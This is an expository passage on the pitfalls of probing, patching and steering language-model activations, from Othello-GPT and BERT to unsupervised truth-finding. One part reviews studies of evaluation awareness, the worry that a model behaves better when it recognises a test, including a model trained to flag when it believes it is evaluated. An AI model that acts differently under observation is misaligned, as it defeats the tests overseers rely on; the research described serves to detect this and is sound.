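A disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, so no linear probe can compute it from those two inputs. Let o be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe computes ao + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding them gives c < 0. An MLP can compute the colour with only two hidden units. If g replaces negative numbers with zero, then g(o + t) + g(−o − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

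So the MLP probe could compute colours that the network may never have represented. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that an MLP probe did something similar with "proper noun" and "ends in -s". The network's representation was simple, and it looked complicated because the labels were unsuitable.

The linear colour probe's score of about 75 per cent also fits this account. A linear probe can easily detect whether a square is empty, because that depends only on whether someone has played there. If 53 per cent of squares are empty, and the probe identifies them all and guesses the colours of the rest, it scores 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 76.5 per cent. The share of empty squares depends on which positions the researcher samples. Averaged over the first 59 moves of a full game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, and the same calculation gives 73.4 per cent.

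Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and got almost the same result, with about 75 per cent for colours and up to 99.5 per cent for ownership. They point out that a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to find the legal moves. A network that predicts moves for both sides can therefore use one procedure for both.

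### Interventions that fit both vocabularies

Li and colleagues had already tested whether the network used the board. They changed its activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe reported a different state for one square, and let the network continue from there. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it missed. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler method, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. The average number of errors per position was:

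| Intervention | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Through the non-linear colour probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Along the linear mine/yours direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' intervention method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses information about the board. But the colour probe, whose labels had led to the wrong conclusion about the form of the representation, worked almost as well for flipping discs as the ownership probe. The successful interventions therefore did not show whether the network represents discs by colour or by ownership.

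This is because the turn is fixed at any given move. If black is to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". A more informative experiment would change the network's information about whose turn it is without changing its information about the squares. If the network stores colours, its predictions should switch to the other player's legal moves. If it stores ownership, its predictions should stay the same, because ownership alone determines which moves are legal.

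The attention heads provide evidence that does not depend on any probe's labels. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, almost all heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two kinds. One would expect such heads in a network that works out ownership, although the network could still convert ownership to colours later.

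Nanda and colleagues say the episode illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubt that linearity can always identify the natural concept. Suppose a network that models gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, but one looking for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, would call it linear.

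Nanda and colleagues found that the network also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Probes for the state of each square alone would not have revealed this, because their labels don't include it. Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486, so the information affects the predicted moves.

### Moves that come before the board

If the network first works out the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which applying the network's own output step gave the right set of moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The result was similar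 when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal.

Yet interventions on the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule based on empty squares and their surroundings may often be enough. Alternatively, early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the full board. In either case, the interventions show that changing the internal board can change the network's answer, but they don't establish that the network needs the board to reach that answer.

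Hazineh and colleagues also found places where the board is decodable but seems to have no influence. They changed activations in one layer at a time so that the linear probe would decode a different board. In their eight-layer network, this changed the predicted moves mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had almost no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was about as accurate there as anywhere. The information stays in the residual stream after the network stops using it. In a one-layer network whose moves were legal about 95 per cent of the time, the board was again linearly decodable but the intervention failed.

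### One board, several sets of parts

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network has a second copy of the board. They trained a linear probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, and reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then removed the two directions that separated the probe's three classes and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe reached 33 per cent accuracy, and they concluded that the board representation is unique.

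The fall is large, but the 33 per cent figure is suspicious. Choosing at random among the three classes would give that score, whereas always answering "empty" would be right about half the time. A properly trained probe should do at least that well, unless the score weights the three classes equally. Even a perfect version of this test would rule out only other linear copies. It would miss a non-linear copy, just as the first linear probes failed to detect the colours.

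The same study describes individual neurons by decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activity. Switching off the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move legal, lowered the move's probability more when that pattern made it legal than when a different one did, so the trees do more than summarise correlations. But Singh and colleagues gave the trees squares already labelled as mine, yours or empty, so the trees' success cannot independently show that the network uses these terms.

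The division of the board into parts is also open to choice. The linear probes use 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each square in each state. They do not record that "A1 is mine" and "B7 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe the same board with one vector r for each square s and one vector f for each state c (mine, yours or empty). Their probe turns the activation h into a matrix B and computes

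score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

and M is a linear map that the probe learns. With 52 numbers for each square and only two for each state, it reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size by a standard method gave only 85 per cent, so the division into squares and states captures real regularities. Furthermore, about 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. This was well above the share in control runs, including one with random codes in place of the network's activations.

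Interventions through this probe changed the predicted moves about as successfully as those through the linear probes. This is expected, because each score is still a linear function of h and the two kinds of probe yield very similar directions. A version that also divides squares into rows and columns worked too. The tests therefore do not show whether the network represents the board as 192 separate facts, as squares combined with owners, or as rows and columns combined with owners. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses their form, and they note that a researcher must know in advance what structure to look for.

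### Information a network keeps without needing it

The Othello board was at least useful for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where the probed property, tense, could not help. The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

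Probes for tense did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses and networks trained on the past tense alone. For a network that adds up its word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.4 per cent after mixed-tense training and 82.2 per cent after past-tense training. For a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, it was 80.4 and 78.4 per cent. Chance was 50 per cent. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training data.

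Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text and already contained a good deal of grammar. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the adding network fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. This was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not the training data included different tenses.

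They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c", which had no bearing on the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training does not necessarily penalise a network for keeping information it doesn't need, so irrelevant information can survive if the network has spare capacity.

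### Removing a property and measuring the loss

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does this with BERT in four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction w of length one, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w.
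3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure how many words it now gets wrong.

Removing many directions could do damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. The results for BERT's final layer, in per cent except for the number of directions, were:

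| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
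| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly, a high score because the word to predict was visible in the input. A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions, while removing part-of-speech information harmed them a lot. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to estimate it well.

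The evidence is much more convincing for part of speech in 12 classes than for grammatical relations. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing part of speech still lowered its accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6. The loss was greatest for grammatical words such as "the" and "and". Accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent for determiners, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 for nouns.

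Removing a concept at the final layer is also weak evidence about whether earlier layers use it. When the word was masked, removing information about where phrases start did some harm in the middle layers. BERT may use phrase boundaries there but no longer need them by the final layer.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure removes only linear information, and that it may also remove other properties correlated with the target. To partly check for the second problem, they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech in 12 classes, but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations had therefore destroyed other information too. In the politeness example, the procedure would likewise remove most traces of "please".

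### A patch that opens an unused path

Patching can also give a misleading result when a researcher applies it to a single direction. The procedure takes an activation h_B from one run and replaces only its component along a direction v of length one with the component from another run, h_A:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

If the output changes as though the concept had changed, it is tempting to conclude that v represents the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why this may be wrong. They use a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, u₁ = x, u₂ = 0 and u₃ = x, with

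output = 0·u₁ + 2·u₂ + 1·u₃

Only u₃ carries the input to the output, because u₁ records the input but has no effect on the output, and u₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that excludes u₃, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output that x = 5 produces. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from u₁ and passes it to the output through u₂, a path that the network never uses on its own.

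Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Gradient descent found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. An MLP's hidden activations are especially prone to this problem because they have more dimensions than its output, so many directions in them have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where the Othello researchers intervened, less prone to it. There they found a direction for name order that also passed further tests of its role in the computation.

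To detect the problem, they divide v into a part that has no effect on the layer's output and a remainder. If the patch works much less well with the remainder alone, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply this test to (0, 0, 1) in the three-unit network, the direction of the unit that actually determines the output. Its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test rejects a good direction.

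The misleading direction does better by the same calculation, with 40 per cent of the effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly add that rescaling the remainder to length one would make the good direction look even worse. After rescaling, both directions have the remainder (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives exactly 5. The test fails to separate the good direction from the bad one in this example, with or without rescaling. The rescaled test may be more informative for an MLP layer in a language model, because such a layer has many output dimensions.

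Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". Inputs can cause variation along directions that later parts of the network do not use, and they see this as a fact about how networks represent things. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP patches produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 itself solves 91.6 per cent of the sentences. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

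These are good reasons to doubt the test and how much the GPT-2 example shows. But the three-unit network shows that a completely successful patch can work through a path that carries no signal in ordinary use. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is as good as (0, 0, 1) for controlling the output, but not for explaining how the network copies its input.

### The best direction for detecting and the best for steering

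Researchers also use concept directions to steer models. They add a direction to the activations to push the output towards the concept. In Othello-GPT, the probe's directions worked well for this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines whether probe directions also work well for steering truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

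The difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Δμ, is a common choice for steering. The best direction for detection is often different, because a probe can also use the second direction to cancel noise. Suppose one number in the activation rises with both the politeness and the length of a request, and another rises with length alone:

h₁ = politeness + length

h₂ = length

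If polite and rude requests are equally long on average, Δμ points along h₁ only. But the best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals politeness. The probe's direction includes h₂ even though h₂ alone contains no information about politeness. Steering along this direction would raise h₁ and lower h₂, which would also change the model's representation of length.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a continuous series of directions between these two extremes:

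w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ measures how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction adjust strongly for this variation, as the probe in the example does, while a very large λ gives Δμ. They set the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Otherwise a direction could seem better just because it disturbed the model more.

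The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best in directions closer to Δμ than those of the best probes. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, with ten depths tested in each model. Sadeghi and Becker counted the pattern as holding if the near-best steering directions lay "at or beyond" the near-best probing directions, on the side of Δμ, so a tie would also count.

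The practical difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment it had 99 to 111 per cent, so steering with it instead of Δμ weakened the effect little or not at all. These results come from directions calculated by the formula above, not from probes trained in the usual way. Also, directions that disturb unrelated text equally may disturb the task itself by different amounts.

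A researcher could call either direction "the truthfulness direction", but one is better for detecting truthful answers and the other for producing them. How directions compare also depends on the texts used. In the main experiment on sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than Δμ. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third.

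## How the choice of example texts shapes a concept direction

Sadeghi and Becker's Δμ, the difference between average activations on two sets of example texts, is one of the simplest concept directions. Researchers use the same method for refusal, truthfulness and many other concepts. It involves no training, so what the direction represents depends largely on which texts the researcher chooses.

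### Two averages and a subtraction

To build the direction, a researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

A new text with activation h then gets the score w·h. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build a direction for whether a model is being tested. One prompt in each pair had a line such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other had a line such as "You are talking to a real user:".

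The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. It keeps everything that differs between them on average, including differences the researcher did not have in mind. In the politeness example, where T is politeness and N is the word "please", suppose that politeness adds a vector u to the activation and "please" adds a vector v:

h = Tu + Nv + everything else

If everything else is the same on average in both sets, then

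w = u + (share of polite requests with "please" − share of rude requests with "please") × v

These shares are 90 and 10 per cent in the company's files, so w = u + 0.8v. If u and v have length one and are at right angles, making a rude request polite raises its score by 1, and adding "please" raises it by 0.8. If "please" is equally common in both sets, w = u.

The texts without the concept matter just as much. If the researcher compared polite requests with weather reports, w would also include the difference between a request and a report.

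### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

The right example texts are harder to find for "being evaluated". Researchers worry that a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, so they look in its activations for signs that it has recognised a test. But many texts could indicate a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six that do and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, making 36 pairs. Every pair framed the same tasks, so any difference between the directions computed from two pairs had to come from the framing.

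Noël then measured how well each direction separated 400 other prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across layers. A score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3, so a direction that ranks the prompts in reverse can score as high as one that ranks them correctly.

Three of the combinations shared one evaluation text, which announces that human supervisors are watching the session, and differed only in how they described ordinary use. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the scores were:

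| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Depending on the wording, a researcher could conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, less aware, or neither. But the correlations are based on only four models, and the −0.82 is due entirely to the smallest one, since the other three scores are nearly equal.

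Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. To see whether the difference in sign was noise, Noël split the 400 prompts randomly in half and computed each wording's trend in each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.874, after a correction for the smaller number of prompts. Each wording therefore gives a repeatable trend for these four models, but other models of the same sizes might not follow it.

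Noël uses this result to explain why two studies disagree. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rises with model size, while Manek reported the opposite in 2026. Both published correlations fall within the range of correlations across the 36 wordings, but that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, so almost any correlation would. The two studies also tested different generations of models, which could explain the disagreement equally well.

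The directions also differed between wordings. Two directions built from the same wording but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way. Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because both sides of each comparison contain the same task, which mostly cancels. A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly. In a set of prompts that Manek released, where the texts vary more, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.931.

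A cosine of 0.37 is still well above what unrelated directions would have in a space with so many dimensions. Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions to a part that all wordings share, 39.9 per cent to the choice of evaluation text and 31.5 per cent to the choice of deployment text. This is plausible because subtracting "private everyday chat" from "supervised trial" leaves differences between private and public and between chatting and working, as well as the difference in supervision.

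### How much of the score belongs to the model

To measure the effect of wording, Noël borrows generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on how the experimenter chose to measure. For example, 36 examiners might mark the essays of four students. A strict examiner lowers every mark but leaves the ranking unchanged. If examiners prefer different students, however, the ranking depends on who does the marking, and giving the same examiner more essays to read won't remove that dependence.

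Here the students are the models, the examiners are the wordings and the essays are the prompts. The reliability of a ranking based on k wordings and n sets of prompts is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + P/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance due to stable differences between models. W is the variance due to models responding differently to changes in wording, P is the same for prompts, and R is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only stable differences, and 0.8 is a common standard.

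Differences among the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the total variance in the score. W was 13.4 times as large as P. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018, and an unlimited number of prompts would raise it only to 0.021. An unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. Reaching 0.8 would require both more wordings and more prompts.

Published descriptions of the method also don't specify choices such as which layers and tokens to include. When Noël varied these choices, they accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, the largest single share.

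These figures depend on four small models from one family, and on wordings that Noël wrote to differ from one another. Reruns on two further families gave milder results. The model's share was 3.2 per cent for Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent for OLMo-2. In both families, some wordings again gave a positive trend and others a negative one. For OLMo-2, however, 83 per cent of the wordings gave a positive trend, so a researcher who picked one at random would usually have found a positive trend. In every family, W was larger than the variance due to the model.

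Noël's claim is about the measurement. A model could recognise tests perfectly well and still receive scores that depend mostly on the wording.

### Tests that look like tests

Of the 400 prompts used for scoring, the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the rest are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. It associated words such as "choices" with tests and words such as "write" with ordinary use. Any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format will therefore score well.

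Noël also built directions that could not contain information about evaluation, by adapting the idea of a control task to a method without training. Manek's direction is an average of differences aᵢ − bᵢ over 204 pairs of prompts. Noël gave each difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

Across four models and two prompt formats, these random directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of Manek's published scores. In two of the eight cases, they scored higher than the published direction. Even a meaningless direction therefore normally scores well above zero, partly because the score uses the best of many layers and ignores the sign.

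Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format using linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests did so almost perfectly. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

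Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context, and its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent. This probe classified every conversational evaluation prompt correctly. But those prompts were opening lines from a collection of everyday dialogues, and nothing in an opening line shows that it is a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collection rather than evaluation.

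Heidari and colleagues found that their direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and that a random direction did worse. Their 16 pairs differ only in the announcement, so format is not a confound within the pairs. But they tested the direction on prompts from a benchmark and a collection of user conversations, so format could still have contributed to the result.

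All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, although a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5 27B trained to add the sign § to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested. The model used the sign in fewer than 1 per cent of answers when it was told that it was not being tested. Telling it that it was being tested raised the rate on most datasets, for example from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent on a set of harmful requests.

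Using the sign as the label, they tested four difference-of-means directions, each computed from a different set of contrasting texts. Each direction's median AUC across four datasets was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. One direction reached 0.931 on a single dataset, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUC of 0.973. The sign is an imperfect label because the model uses it mainly for questions that look like exam questions and rarely when only the intent of a request is suspicious, but a direction for "being evaluated" should still detect the exam-like questions.

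On ordinary user conversations, adding the direction that reached 0.931 raised the rate of the sign from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.9 per cent. But on the same conversations, the direction predicted the sign slightly worse than chance. So a direction can influence whether a model treats a prompt as a test without predicting whether the model already does.

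### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Multiple-choice format is a nuisance attribute for the concept of being evaluated. Klein measured how strongly probes respond to nuisance attributes, using the fact that T and T + αN classify equally well. In psychology, the requirement that a measure should not vary with something else once its target is held fixed is part of discriminant validity. Klein tests it with edits that change the nuisance but leave the target alone:

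CF_N = (average change in the score when only N changes) / (average gap in the score between T = 1 and T = 0)

For the score T + 0.5N this gives 0.5, and for the direction u + 0.8v above it gives 0.8.

Klein trained 70 probes in each setting, including differences of means and logistic regressions at seven layers. In restaurant reviews, the target was whether the reviewer liked the service and the nuisance was whether they liked the food. In biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance was their gender. In the training texts, the nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time. Among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, with an AUROC difference of less than 0.01, the results were:

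| Target and nuisance | Model | Number of probes | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Service and food | Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma 2 9B | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |

For some of these probes, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from bad to good. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to such rewrites. The rank correlation between accuracy and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

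Klein also trained probes for negative sentiment in product reviews. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64 per cent against 30), while first-person words such as "I" or "my" are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with sentiment in the training texts, the probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation. A researcher therefore cannot rule out a nuisance just because it is normally unrelated to the concept, since a correlation in the chosen examples can be enough to affect the probe.

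The systematic effect mostly disappeared when target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training texts. CF_N stayed within ±0.08 for the biographies and product reviews. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28, and larger shifts in opposite directions for individual reviews partly cancel out in this average.

Balancing the texts may not be enough, as the algebra for the politeness example suggests. If u and v are not at right angles, "please" still changes the score when w = u, because adding v changes it by u·v. Klein found that the directions for service and food were strongly aligned, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. This alignment predicted how sensitive the difference of means was to food after balanced training, with an average error of 0.11. Logistic probes were much less affected, since they can adjust their direction to cancel the overlap.

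Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also controlled the correlation between concepts. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. The outputs of linear probes matched the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of roughly 0.5, and less well above that. Moderate correlation may therefore do little harm, at least for simple sentences and a handful of concepts.

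Mueller and colleagues also tested whether separating concepts in the activations makes it possible to change them separately. Individual SAE latents mostly predicted only one concept, but steering with the latent that best matched a concept changed other concepts too. In one typical case, the effect on the intended concept was 29 per cent of the combined effects on all unrelated values. There were seven to nine of these, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so the intended effect was at least twice the average unintended one.

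### Looking for truth without labels

If labels and example texts bring in the researcher's concepts, one might try to do without labels. This is especially attractive when the concept is truth, because a researcher can label statements only by what people believe, while the aim may be to find out what the model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

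1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the activations of both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No", so that the final word no longer separates them.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

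No one labels the answers. Instead, training minimises, on average over the questions,

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. On one model, prompts containing wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not reduce CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way the CCS loss requires.

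Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. Take any property h of the questions that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let the probe answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

No probe can do better, whatever h is. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether a linear probe can compute h from the activations and whether training will find such a probe, because the proof guarantees neither.

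In one experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was given film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding the main pattern in unlabelled data, also picked out the added words. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about sentiment was still present.

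In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of the review held by a character called Alice, and the methods predicted that opinion. In another, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only detect whether Alice's word and the proposed answer are the same, rather than represent her opinion as such.

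This detail also explains how a planted word can mislead CCS. If "Shed" simply added a vector to the activation, it would shift both versions of a question equally, and the probe could not use that shift to give them opposite scores. The network must combine the word with the answer, so that "Shed" shifts the "positive" version one way and the "negative" version the other.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that uses this structure. It averages the two versions of each question, which cancels anything opposite in the two, including truth. It then sorts the questions into clusters by what remains, for example "Banana" and "Shed", and subtracts the averages separately within each cluster. This removes the misleading shift, because the shift is the same for every question in a cluster. But if most of the right answers in one cluster were "positive", the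 subtraction would also remove some of the information about truth.

The consistency requirement probably contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, even though PCA ignores consistency. The choice of texts also mattered, since adding an instruction to interpret questions literally improved the unsupervised methods' accuracy on Chinchilla for a set of questions about common misconceptions. The methods provide no basis for deciding whether to include that instruction.

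In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests with a wider range of methods and more natural distractions. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods predicted the statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was true. Probes trained on easy labelled comparisons, in the hope that they would also work on harder questions, were unreliable too. Combining several unsupervised probes, or combining unsupervised training with easy labelled examples, sometimes did better but was still not reliable.

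### Remedies and their costs

Using several wordings takes little computing time. Noël's main experiments took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. For OLMo-2, ten wordings would be enough to rank the models with a reliability of 0.8. For Qwen2.5, nine would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but Noël measured much smaller differences. Adding wordings also cannot remove an irrelevant feature that all of them share, such as a formal tone in every evaluation text. Random-sign directions also take little computing time, and they show how high a score must be to be meaningful.

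Balancing the texts requires labels for the nuisance variable and enough examples of unusual combinations, such as female surgeons. In Klein's biographies, 85 per cent of the surgeons are men and 91 per cent of the nurses are women. A researcher who balanced gender within each profession by discarding texts would keep only 30 of every 100 surgeons and 18 of every 100 nurses.

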